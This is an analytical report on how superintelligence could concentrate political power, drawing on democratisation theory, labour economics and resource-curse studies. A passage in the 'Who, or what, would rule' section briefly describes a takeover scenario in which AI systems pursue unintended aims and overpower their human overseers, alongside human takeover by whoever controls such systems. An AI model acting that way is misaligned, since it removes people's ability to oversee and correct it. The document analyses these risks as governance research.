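# How a Transition to Superintelligence Could Change Who Holds Power and How Institutions Work

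## What promises of abundance leave unanswered

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. Most public discussion of it is about either what it could do for medicine and incomes or whether people could control it. Fewer writers have asked what would happen to political power if machines did most of the work that economies, governments and armies now need from people, who can refuse to do it.

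Writers on the subject use several terms loosely. In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well as they can. Superintelligence means AI well above that level. The transition is the period from today's AI to a world in which superintelligence does most economically and militarily important work. An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what those entitled to direct it intend. Who is entitled to direct it is a legal and political question that engineering can't settle.

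An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do most AI research, because better systems do better research, which produces better systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how fast AI research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. If AI systems one day match the world's human researchers in total output, and both trends still hold, multiplying them implies that AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year from then on. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade, with faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields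 that need slow or expensive experiments. Much of this depends on the trends lasting that long.

### The case for abundance

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei described in detail what could go right with AI. He runs Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time), so he has a commercial interest in this optimistic view. He writes that he had avoided the subject partly because he feared sounding like a propagandist.

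Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on a task, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His argument about medicine rests on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. If the main limit is a shortage of talent, millions of AI researchers might raise the rate of discovery tenfold. He doubts they could raise it a hundredfold, because cells grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.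 He therefore estimates that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

The possible benefits include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. For poor countries, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" of 20% annual economic growth, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. Ten years at that rate would multiply output about sixfold. Ignoring population growth, that would raise sub-Saharan Africa's output per person from the $2,000 he cites to roughly $12,000, near China's present level. Several East Asian economies sustained growth of about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, half the rate in the scenario. Amodei says he does not expect the scenario by default.

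He is most confident about health, less confident about economic growth, and sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will by its nature favour democracy and peace. He notes that better surveillance and propaganda would help autocrats. He proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI and stay there, but this would leave the contest between democracy and autocracy within each country unresolved.

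Promises of abundance also leave open how people would earn a living. Amodei argues that people would do well for a while, because if AI handles 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and the person doing it earns more. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this stops working. A universal basic income, meaning a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, might be part of the answer, though in 2024 he suspected it would be a small part. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was writing about how to fund one through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, and worrying about an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting".

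Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, has made the boldest version of the income promise. In April 2026, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, he called for the federal government to send cheques to Americans who lose work to AI, providing a "universal high income". The cheques could cause inflation by adding money to the economy, but Musk argues that AI and robots would increase the supply of goods by far more than the cheques increase the supply of money, so prices need not rise. Semafor, a news site, lists the usual objections: the cost, research suggesting that experiments with basic income have not worked as intended, and doubt about whether mass unemployment will come at all. These objections are fair, but even if they all proved wrong and the policy worked as promised, it would still matter who owns the robots and who can stop the cheques.

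### Rich and without a say

Wealth does not protect a person from the people who control it. If a ten-year-old inherits a hundred million dollars, trustees decide where she lives, which school she attends and how much she may spend, and her wishes do not bind them. She is protected by a court that can remove bad trustees and by a rule that gives her control of the money at a set age. An adult in 2045 might receive a comfortable monthly income from a fund that owns the machines. If the fund's managers start cutting payments to people who criticise them, that income gives her no way to stop them. She would need a court that the managers cannot ignore, or something they value that she can withhold.

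Rose Hadshar describes the same combination in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She writes that AI might give most people better material conditions than the very richest have today, "if the powerful chose to allow it", but that they could still have no political influence.

The AI Pledge for Humanity, in which basic income campaigners call for a permanent "AI dividend", argues that unconditional income gives people bargaining power because it leaves them free to say no. This is true when they deal with employers. Someone whose rent is safe can turn down a bad job, and the employer then has to offer a better one because it needs somebody to do the work. But the income gives people no bargaining power over whoever pays it, and it stays unconditional only as long as the payer keeps that promise.

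Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, told an interviewer in May 2026 that he no longer thought fixed cash payments would be enough on their own, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). He now favours public wealth funds or a "universal basic compute" (compute being the computing power used to train and run AI), so that citizens would hold a stake in what AI produces. A stake is probably harder to take away than a payment, provided that it comes with voting rights and that courts enforce it.

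The heir and the pensioner of 2045 both lack power, which Stead and Hobbs define in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom power was the probability that someone in a social relationship could carry out his will even when others resisted. The heir may get most of what she wants, but she doesn't secure it, because she gets it only when the trustees happen to agree. Because Weber treats power as a probability, it comes in degrees. One voter in a large democracy has very little of it, while several million who vote the same way have a lot. The word "including" means the definition also covers power that meets no resistance, for instance because the people affected never learn that anyone had a choice.

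Some might argue that comfort is enough even without a political voice, and Hadshar gives that view some room. Much repression exists to keep rulers in place, so a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to jail critics, and decent people might end up in charge. The disagreement is partly philosophical. If a political voice matters only because it wards off tyranny, people would have little to object to under a benevolent ruler who could permanently guarantee everyone's welfare. They would still be wronged, however well they lived, if justice requires that they have a voice. But even the first view depends on a guarantee that is hard to see how anyone could provide. Hadshar does not find the reassuring arguments very compelling, and she seems right on this point, since a ruler whom nobody can resist could change his mind without consequence.

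### Who, or what, would rule

Disempowerment, in which most people lose influence over decisions that shape their lives, could leave a few people, AI systems or nobody in charge. A few people might rule by directing AI systems that do the work of employees, officials and soldiers. AI systems might rule after pursuing aims that nobody intended and overpowering their human overseers. Or companies, ministries and voters might hand over decisions one by one because machines make them faster and more cheaply, until the results no longer follow from anyone's intentions or any single system's plan.

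Hadshar separates these cases and warns that there is no clear boundary between rule by people and rule by AI. For example, a president might sign whatever an AI adviser drafts. He governs on paper, but whether he governs in practice depends on what happens the first time he disagrees with a draft. If he has lost the ability to judge the drafts, he may never disagree.

The distinction matters because alignment, the subject of most technical safety work, is the natural defence against rule by AI systems but does little against rule by a few people, who may have the legal right to direct those systems. Alignment could even help them. Hadshar observes that a would-be usurper who could not trust his AI might hold back for fear that it would turn on him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence alongside takeover by AI, and argues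 against the common belief that everything else will resolve itself once alignment works.

Stead and Hobbs call a gain in power "extreme" only when AI lets a single actor or small group acquire it, it severely disempowers a majority of people, and it becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that becomes very rich does not meet this definition through its wealth alone.

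### How power is spread today

Against that threshold, world output looks fairly dispersed today. By Hadshar's figures, no country earns more than a quarter of it and no company earns as much as 1%. The country figure is borderline, since the United States earns about a quarter at market exchange rates. For companies, Hadshar compares the $680 billion in sales of Walmart, which she gives as the largest by revenue, with world output of $110 trillion. The result, about 0.6%, overstates Walmart's share because sales include the cost of everything the company buys from its suppliers, whereas world output counts only the value that each producer adds.

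Hadshar acknowledges that the present is unfair. Income is a rough proxy for power, and more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections, and within many of those countries power is already about as concentrated as a modern state allows. Across the world as a whole, though, anyone with large ambitions currently has to buy from, hire, persuade or fight people who control nearly everything else, and the transition to superintelligence could change that.

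The timing is disputed, but AI in December 2026 is already strong enough to make the question practical. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians ran those checks within a day. Alpöge steered the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI included proving unsolved theorems. In June he reported that AI also writes most of the code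 at the major AI companies, four years after models could barely produce a coherent line. He thinks another year or two on the same trend would probably bring the rest of his definition. In an older survey that Hadshar cites, AI researchers were far more cautious, giving even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to start early even on the slower forecast, which is that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. Until then nobody can be sure of coming out ahead, so a party that expects it might lose has some reason to sign.

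## Why elites came to share power, and how automation changes the bargain

Ruling elites have shared power before, often because they feared losing all of it. In November 1830 the new British prime minister, Earl Grey, told the House of Lords that he wanted to reform Parliament "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 492,700 to 806,000, which was still only about one man in seven. After a further act in 1884, about 60% of men could vote, and in 1918 Parliament extended the vote to all men over 21 and many women over 30.

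### Why a vote is worth more than a promise

In their 2006 book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave an influential explanation of why elites would share power. They describe a society in which a small, rich elite controls the government. The citizens are poorer, have no vote and greatly outnumber the elite. The elite has de jure power, which comes from the rules. The citizens can have only de facto power, which comes from what they can do to others by striking, rioting or, in the extreme, overthrowing the government.

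De facto power rarely lasts. People who stay at home also benefit from a successful revolt, so each person would rather let others take the risk. Organisers get round this by rewarding those who join. During the Vietnamese revolution, the Viet Minh gave land to peasants who cooperated, although as communists they favoured collective farms. Even so, few people stay mobilised for long, and a serious threat to elites often arises only after a war, a failed harvest or a depression.

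An elite facing such a threat can repress it, buy it off with transfers of income, or give the citizens the vote. The elite loses less by making transfers than by extending the vote, but the citizens have little reason to trust a promise of future transfers, because the elite gains nothing by paying once the crowds have gone home. They may therefore reject an offer that would satisfy them if they believed it. The vote is more credible because it changes who sets future taxes. To take it back, the elite has to overturn the constitution, which is riskier than stopping payments. J. R. Stephens, a leader of the Chartist campaign to win the vote for British working men, described universal suffrage as a way to secure a good coat, a good hat, a good roof and a good dinner.

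Acemoglu teaches a version of the model at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (*Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, 2026) that can be used to calculate how much more a vote is worth than a promise of transfers. Suppose a serious threat arises in one year out of ten, and people value next year's income at 95% of this year's. The elite pays only when threatened, so for citizens deciding during a year of threat, its promise is worth 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%, of what the same transfer would be worth if it came every year. A vote that secures the transfer every year is therefore worth about seven times as much. If threats arose every other year, the promise would be worth 52.5%, and the elite could more often prevent revolt with transfers alone. Citizens who could threaten the elite at any time would not need the vote at all. Citizens can also strengthen the promise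 by resolving to revolt at the next opportunity if the elite stops paying, though Acemoglu shows that this makes only limited transfers credible.

In the model, democracy emerges only at moderate levels of inequality. When inequality is low, citizens have little to gain from revolt, so the elite can ignore them. When it is very high, a democratic majority would vote for heavy taxes, so the elite would rather use repression. Acemoglu and Robinson use Singapore as an example of the first case and apartheid South Africa as an example of the second.

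### When revolt pays

Acemoglu and Robinson write θ for the elite's share of all income and μ for the share of the economy that a revolt would destroy. If the citizens do nothing, they keep 1 − θ. If they revolt, they take everything that survives, which is 1 − μ. Revolt therefore pays when 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, or more simply when

θ > μ.

For example, if the elite takes 60% of income and a revolt would destroy 30% of the economy, the citizens would get 40% of the present total without a revolt and 70% with one. Knowing this, the elite hands over just enough to make revolt not worthwhile, provided that taxes can raise that much. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of how capitalism survives its crises, points out that if the elite always concedes enough, nobody ever observes a revolution, so the evidence to look for is whether concessions rise and fall with the threat.

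In the book's main model, a revolt always succeeds once the citizens have organised one, so the model cannot show how better weapons or surveillance would affect the chance of success. An extension that is not in the book adds a probability of success, p, and assumes that failed rebels get nothing. Citizens who revolt can then expect a share of p(1 − μ). An elite that leaves them less than this invites a revolt, so citizens can enforce this share by threat alone.

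If a revolt has a 60% chance of success and would destroy 30% of the economy, the enforceable share is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If new technology cuts the chance of success to 1% and nothing else changes, the enforceable share falls to 0.7%.

Suppose the same technology also makes output a hundred times larger. Then 0.7% of the new output equals 70% of today's. The citizens as a group would be about two-thirds richer than when they could enforce a 42% share of today's output, and the elite would still keep 99.3% of the new output. But the citizens would have almost no power. If a revolt's chance of success fell again, to one in a thousand, the elite could cut the citizens' income by nine-tenths without fearing a revolt.

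These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on what happens to failed rebels. In an aside about collective action, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that they keep their normal income. Under that assumption, even a small chance of success is worth taking, and only the burden of taking part deters people. So a low p weakens citizens mainly where failure is dangerous, such as under governments that imprison or kill failed rebels. People who dread that outcome would accept even less than p(1 − μ). The formula also leaves out anything citizens might receive through elections, courts or generosity.

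### Between industrialisation and automation

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has used this theory to argue that democracy suits the period between industrialisation and full automation, and may not outlast it. He notes that states have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Democracy in ancient Greece also lasted a couple of centuries and then disappeared. This history is some reason for caution about assuming that democracy will last, but not a strong one, because nobody has counted how many trends of that length later reverse. Some new movements, such as Christianity and Islam, have lasted.

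The economic part of his argument is stronger. In a farming society the elite's wealth is mostly land, which a new government can divide among the people who work it, so landowners have good reason to fear voters. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial owners also gain from some of what voters want, such as schools that produce skilled workers. Industrialisation also makes it more dangerous for them to refuse reform. Workers live close together in cities, where they can organise, and governments train many of them to use weapons. A strike in one industry can stop several others that depend on it.

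Full automation would undo much of this. People couldn't gain anything by withholding their work if it had no value, and a government that didn't need conscripts wouldn't have to worry about them refusing to serve. Machines might also put down protests more effectively than police officers. Garfinkel adds that elites would have more to lose from democracy. If most people lived on welfare payments and a few lived on investments, voters would probably want to redistribute far more, and they could do so without discouraging anyone from working. He says he would bet against democracy if he had to bet, but that nobody can be confident about any of this.

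Owners' willingness to accept democracy depends partly on whether they can move their wealth. A data centre is nearly as hard to move as a farm, which would make its owners fear taxation, but they can copy the AI model running inside it to another country in hours. If most of the value is in the model, owners could threaten to leave, as industrialists did. They would then have less reason to fear voters than Garfinkel suggests, though they still would not need voters' labour.

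In 2006, Acemoglu and Robinson were optimistic about democracy's future. One of their main reasons was that workers' skills were becoming more important relative to land and machinery, which they expected to create a large middle class and make political conflict less intense. By the same reasoning, automation that replaced skilled workers would be grounds for pessimism.

### Soldiers, schools and growth

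Fear of revolt is only one explanation for the spread of democracy. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the alternatives, covering what elites gained by sharing power and why democracies then lasted. Automation could affect each of these causes differently.

Rulers who needed mass armies had to persuade ordinary men to risk their lives, and found this easier when they also extended political rights. Wars also required higher taxes, and people asked for the vote in return. Most European laws granting universal suffrage date from around the time of major wars. In Britain, politicians negotiated the 1918 act extending the vote during the First World War, when they needed working people to fight and to make munitions. They had also seen the Russian Revolution of 1917, so it is hard to tell how far they acted out of gratitude, need or fear.

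Timing alone is weak evidence that rulers extended the vote to motivate soldiers, because major wars also bring down governments and start revolutions. The political scientist Adam Przeworski analysed 348 extensions of the franchise and found little or no statistical support for this explanation. It probably fits some countries well, including Britain in 1918, but it doesn't explain the general pattern. Where it does fit, autonomous weapons would weaken the reason for sharing power, because an army of them doesn't need the consent of millions of recruits.

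Another explanation is that industry needed educated workers, which made public schooling attractive to the people who would pay for it. Von Knebel objects that schooling takes decades to pay off and benefits employers in general, so any one factory owner had little reason to give up power for it. Education more plausibly strengthened workers once they had jobs that few others could do. AI companies still compete fiercely for skilled engineers, but they need few of them, and that competition gives the rest of the population no leverage.

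Democracies may also have lasted because they did better than their rivals. Acemoglu and colleagues found that income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found that democracies were also more inventive, but other studies found no link. Democracies have a good record in war, though this may be partly because they choose their wars more carefully. If AI systems did most research and fought most battles, a free society might have no particular advantage in either.

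Von Knebel thinks the ability to gather information and correct mistakes is the most likely of these advantages to disappear. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy from the centre, and AI might let future planners do so. The argument seems plausible for measuring traffic or electricity use, but less so for finding out what people want or which policies have failed, because people who fear punishment tell the government what it wants to hear. Faster computers do not solve that problem, although close surveillance might reduce it.

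### How well the theory fits the record

The Swing riots, a British rural uprising of 1830–31, offer a good test of whether elites reformed out of fear, because only some places had them. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and found that constituencies close to riots were considerably more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. Other researchers found that the yield on British government bonds rose before the Reform Act and fell back as soon as it passed, which suggests that investors had worried about what would happen without it. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that credible threats also led to reform across nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

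Members of Parliament also seem to have responded to peaceful pressure and to what their areas stood to gain. The Commons passed the reform bill's crucial second reading in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compared how members voted with events in the areas they represented. Violent unrest in towns had some influence and rural riots had none. Petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more than violence, and some members supported the bill because their areas would gain seats. The bill would have failed without these influences, but with a majority of one, even a small influence could be decisive. Most members did not live in their constituencies, so they may have all feared revolution equally, and comparing constituencies would not reveal such a shared fear.

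Studies of more countries give the theory less support. One scholar examined 16 Western democratisations from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and found significant evidence in only two that fear of revolution prompted reform. *Inequality and Regime Change* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2012) found conflict over the distribution of income in just over half of transitions between 1980 and 2000. Even that figure may overstate support for the theory, since such conflict can occur without causing the transition. Von Knebel concludes that fear of overthrow was probably not the main cause of modern democracy. But much of his evidence is that countries with more privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic, which has little bearing on strikes or mass demonstrations.

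The theory also has trouble with particular cases. White men in the United States gained the vote with relatively little conflict, and northern and western states had extended it to nearly all of them by the early 1820s. In 1928 Britain gave women the vote on the same terms as men, which is hard to explain as a way to avoid a revolt. Even the reform of 1867, which made working men the majority of voters in British towns, is disputed. Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise the recession and the Hyde Park riots of the previous year, while others think a party was looking for new supporters. In his 2026 lectures, Acemoglu says that some of the statistical evidence fits the theory but that much work remains.

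A more basic challenge is that many rulers never meant to give up power. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined every democratisation between 1800 and 2015, 316 episodes under eight definitions, and judged from historical accounts whether rulers had chosen it. Deliberate choice probably explained 22% to 39% of cases, depending on the definition, including reforms to prevent revolution, raise an army or settle a long political deadlock. Mistakes by rulers probably contributed in 67% to 85%. Augusto Pinochet overestimated his popularity in Chile and lost a vote he had expected to win. Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost the war and then lost power. Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions to strengthen the Soviet system, but they undermined it.

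Treisman's method relies on judgement, and mistakes are easier to identify once the outcome is known. He studied only cases in which democracy arrived, so he cannot say how often rulers make similar mistakes and stay in power. Still, a few doubtful classifications are unlikely to explain a gap this large, and it is strong evidence against the idea that democracy usually began as a calculated bargain.

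It counts less against the idea that ordinary people's leverage matters. Galtieri lost power after his defeat because his colleagues deserted him and his opponents could mobilise. A ruler with loyal automated forces might make the same mistake and remain in office, and good AI advice might help him avoid the mistake. This fits with Aleman and Yang's study of transitions around the world from 1970 to 1999, which found that mass mobilisation by the opposition explained transitions well but demands for redistribution did not. If democracy depends on people being able to exploit a ruler's errors, automation threatens it even where no bargain ever took place.

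### Habit and law

These arguments concern how democracies begin. A country that is already democratic might remain so after the original reasons have gone, because its citizens expect to vote and its officials expect to obey the result. Garfinkel accepts that the economic theory neglects culture. Acemoglu rejects the idea that societies become democratic simply by growing wiser, since that would not explain why reform usually comes during a conflict or why it comes to one country decades before another. But culture could still matter a great deal to whether democracy lasts.

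Some evidence suggests that voting creates habits that help protect it. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that people in newly represented areas of England and Wales petitioned Parliament more after 1832, partly because local groups had become better organised. Reform gave people a reason to organise, which made further reform more likely. But activism fell where representation shrank. People who voted regularly but stopped seeing any effect on what the government did might gradually lose the habit.

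Legal rights have not always been enough to preserve democracy. Argentina introduced effective voting for all men in 1912, and the army overthrew the elected government in 1930, after conservatives had lost ground in successive elections. Democracy returned in 1946, 1973 and 1983, and the first two restorations ended in coups. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote is more secure than a promise only because a coup is difficult and damaging. Part of the damage is disrupted production, and there would be less disruption if machines kept working during the coup.

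Aleman and Yang found that a high level of economic and social development was by far the best protection for an existing democracy. Von Knebel cites research showing that wealth makes a slide towards autocracy less likely to begin but does not help to stop one that has started, and that only about a fifth of democracies in that position have avoided collapse. The effect of automation depends on why wealth protects democracy. If people with comfortable lives simply have less to fight over, democracy might be even safer in an automated economy. If rich countries stay democratic because they depend on educated workers, who can organise and withhold their labour, automation could increase wealth while removing the protection. Existing data cannot settle this, because no country has yet become rich with an economy that needs hardly any workers. Oil states come closest, and most of the wealthy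 ones in the Gulf are autocracies.

An elite may also be able to get its way without changing the law. In another of Acemoglu's models, landowners respond to democracy by spending more on lobbying, bribery or intimidation, until they win as often as they did before. He uses it to explain how white landowners in the American South kept black workers poor and repressed after the Civil War, despite emancipation and the vote. Elites do better in this model when they have fewer members, because each has more at stake, and when influence is cheap. AI could make elites smaller and influence cheaper.

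Influencing voters may be cheaper still. *Polarization by Design* (2025) mathematically models elites who need majority approval to act, and in the model AI lowers the cost of shaping what the majority wants. An elite unsure of its future needs then has reason to keep the public closely divided, since it can tip a divided public at little cost. Competition between two elites can either increase or reduce this division. The model assumes that persuasion works, but cheap messages may make people harder to persuade. If persuasion does work, a country could keep free elections and an honest count while its citizens lost most of their influence over the result.

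## What rulers gain from people when machines produce the income

Even a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have a selfish reason to want healthy, educated subjects, because their work pays for the state. How much AGI weakened that reason would depend on what happened to wages and where governments then got their money.

### Wages in an economy that runs on compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work and the stock of compute grows without limit. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless that work expands too. Producing energy is a likely example. Other work is supplementary. For example, the economy could grow indefinitely with the same number of concerts, even though people may love live music. In the model, firms eventually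 automate every bottleneck, because any bottleneck left to people alone would hold back the rest of the economy. Firms may leave some supplementary work to people, where wages are too low to justify using compute instead.

In this economy an hour of work is worth at most the compute it saves. If $30 of compute can replace an hour of an accountant's time, no firm will pay an accountant more than $30 for it. Leaving aside the work that firms never automate,

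output = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is what one unit of compute produces. Labour's share of income is therefore H ÷ (Q + H). Suppose H is 100. When Q is also 100, workers receive half of all income. When Q reaches 9,900, they receive 1%. Their wages are the same in both cases, but output is 50 times larger and the owners of compute have received the whole increase.

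Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By these estimates, today's computers could match between 1,000 and 100,000 of the world's roughly eight billion brains. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, as AI computing power recently has, it would match all eight billion in roughly 12 to 17 years. Labour's share of income would fall to about half around that time, provided that AI could do every job and needed as much compute as a brain does. More efficient software would make this happen sooner.

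Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some could do better by moving to a zone without AGI and producing what they did before, and in a competitive market they would already have done so. Individuals could still lose badly. They have time to change jobs if scarce compute makes automation gradual. But if software is the constraint, the last people able to do an essential job earn a large premium, which they lose as soon as a program can do the job.

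The argument about the zone is weaker than it looks because the zone's residents would need land and energy that the AGI economy would also use. Restrepo accepts this but replies that the sum of wages and income from land would still rise. A worker who owns no land might not share in that gain. People with power would also have to allow the zone to exist.

Some economists doubt that labour's share of income will collapse. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, argues that the worry about tax revenue is overstated and advises governments not to redesign taxes around it. The outcome depends largely on whether AI can do every essential task. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, show that if even a fraction of essential tasks still needed people, workers would move into them and earn high wages, and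 labour would keep a substantial share of income. AI's recent record in mathematics makes it harder to believe that any purely mental task will keep needing people, though it is weaker evidence about nursing or plumbing.

### Whose money the government needs

Modern governments depend mainly on taxing what people earn and spend. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) warn that AI could erode both tax bases just as more people need help. They expect consumption taxes to raise a larger share of revenue at first, since people who no longer earn wages still buy things. Later, AI systems acting on their own might use a growing share of resources, for example to build more chips and power stations. Taxes on human consumption would not cover that activity, so governments would have to tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood treat setting that tax as a harvesting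 problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock, in which the right rate depends on how much people care about the future.

These answers cover how a government could raise the money, but not whom it would have to please to get it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects governments short of income tax to strike a deal with the AI industry, which would pay more in return for a say in what the state funds. A government that gets most of its revenue from five companies has to listen to all of them, whereas it could ignore any one of 100 million taxed workers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the companies most affected by an AI tax have the motive and the means to fill it with exemptions. Countries without large AI companies would be worse off, because a foreign supplier could hold its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge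 its local branch enough to use it that no taxable profit remained.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), argues that governments and companies could neglect people who no longer bring in revenue. It starts from the claim that they look after people because people bring in money or can affect who holds power. For example, governments build schools partly because educated citizens pay more tax, and technology companies provide free meals because a rival might otherwise hire their engineers.

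Drago and Laine's next premise is that AI able to replace workers will produce the income instead, and that a few companies and states will control this AI because it is so expensive to build. Educating people would then earn nothing for whoever paid for it. They reject the common reply that parents will always want human teachers, because demand for teachers is useless if nobody has a reason to fund the school. They also do not think companies would be forced to keep people solvent as customers, since owners could trade land, energy, chips and robots with one another to pursue their own projects, such as settling Mars.

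The remaining premise is that incentives outweigh culture and law in the long run. Drago and Laine accept that culture and law can resist for a long time, but states compete, and a state that spends heavily on people who add nothing to its strength may fall behind one that doesn't. They take an example from ancient warfare, where a small elite in chariots could dominate while weapons were made of scarce bronze, but iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

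Retired people are a problem for this account. They do little paid work and nobody expects them to do more, yet rich democracies spend enormous sums on them. In the United States, poverty among the old fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and research that Carvalho cites attributes the whole fall to higher Social Security benefits. He thinks the system is unaffordable and that no politician could dismantle it. Votes are evidently enough to make a state look after people who bring it no revenue, at least while the votes count. But pensioners also have the support of workers who are paying in and expect to retire themselves, and people living on payments from an automated economy would lack such allies.

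Readers of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that economic pressure works slowly and that a coup, AI-driven propaganda or AI-driven lobbying would probably take people's power away first. One of the authors replied that coups and lobbying become much easier once people have no economic role, and agreed that propaganda is a separate danger, which the essays mention only in passing. The point about coups and lobbying seems right, but it makes the intelligence curse a condition that worsens other dangers, which is a more modest claim than the original.

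### What oil has done to governments

Drago and Laine draw their evidence from rentier states, which live on income from a resource rather than taxes on their people's work. They quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money.

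Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the difference to fear of revolt. Gulf monarchs who faced a credible threat, Oman's above all, built welfare states to stay in power. This supports the view that resource income removes a ruler's economic reason to look after people, but it also shows that a political reason can be enough on its own. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers would still have that political reason after AI, because surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would make revolt hopeless and a ruler who had bought off his people could always return to repression.

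Some versions of the argument rely on poor examples. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing taxes on AI use, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as resource-rich states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public services. Drago and Laine open with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is a poor test of the argument. Its minerals, supposedly worth $24 trillion, are mostly still in the ground and bring in no revenue until they are mined, and decades of war would have impoverished the country even without a resource curse.

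Norway is the standard counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and mining about a third of the Congolese state's, so the share of revenue from a resource evidently does not determine how a government treats people. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, whose 2019 study Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Alaska, where oil funds much of the state government, has also remained a democracy, and since 1982 it has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund.

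Scholars also dispute whether the curse exists. Comparing oil states with other countries can mislead, because oil states may have had weak governments to begin with. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resources to promote dictatorship. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil began to hold back democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of it from foreign companies. If they are right, the danger comes from rulers receiving the income directly. A government that owned the leading AI companies would then resemble an oil state more closely than one that only taxed them.

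Norway and Alaska show only that good institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people. No government has been able to do without its people's labour altogether. Norway gets most of its revenue from outside the oil industry and needs Norwegians to work. Even Saudi Arabia is trying to build an economy that will outlast its oil.

### Concentration, separation and lost skill

Carvalho describes three processes that could amplify the political effects of AI. He presents the result as a catastrophic possibility, not a forecast.

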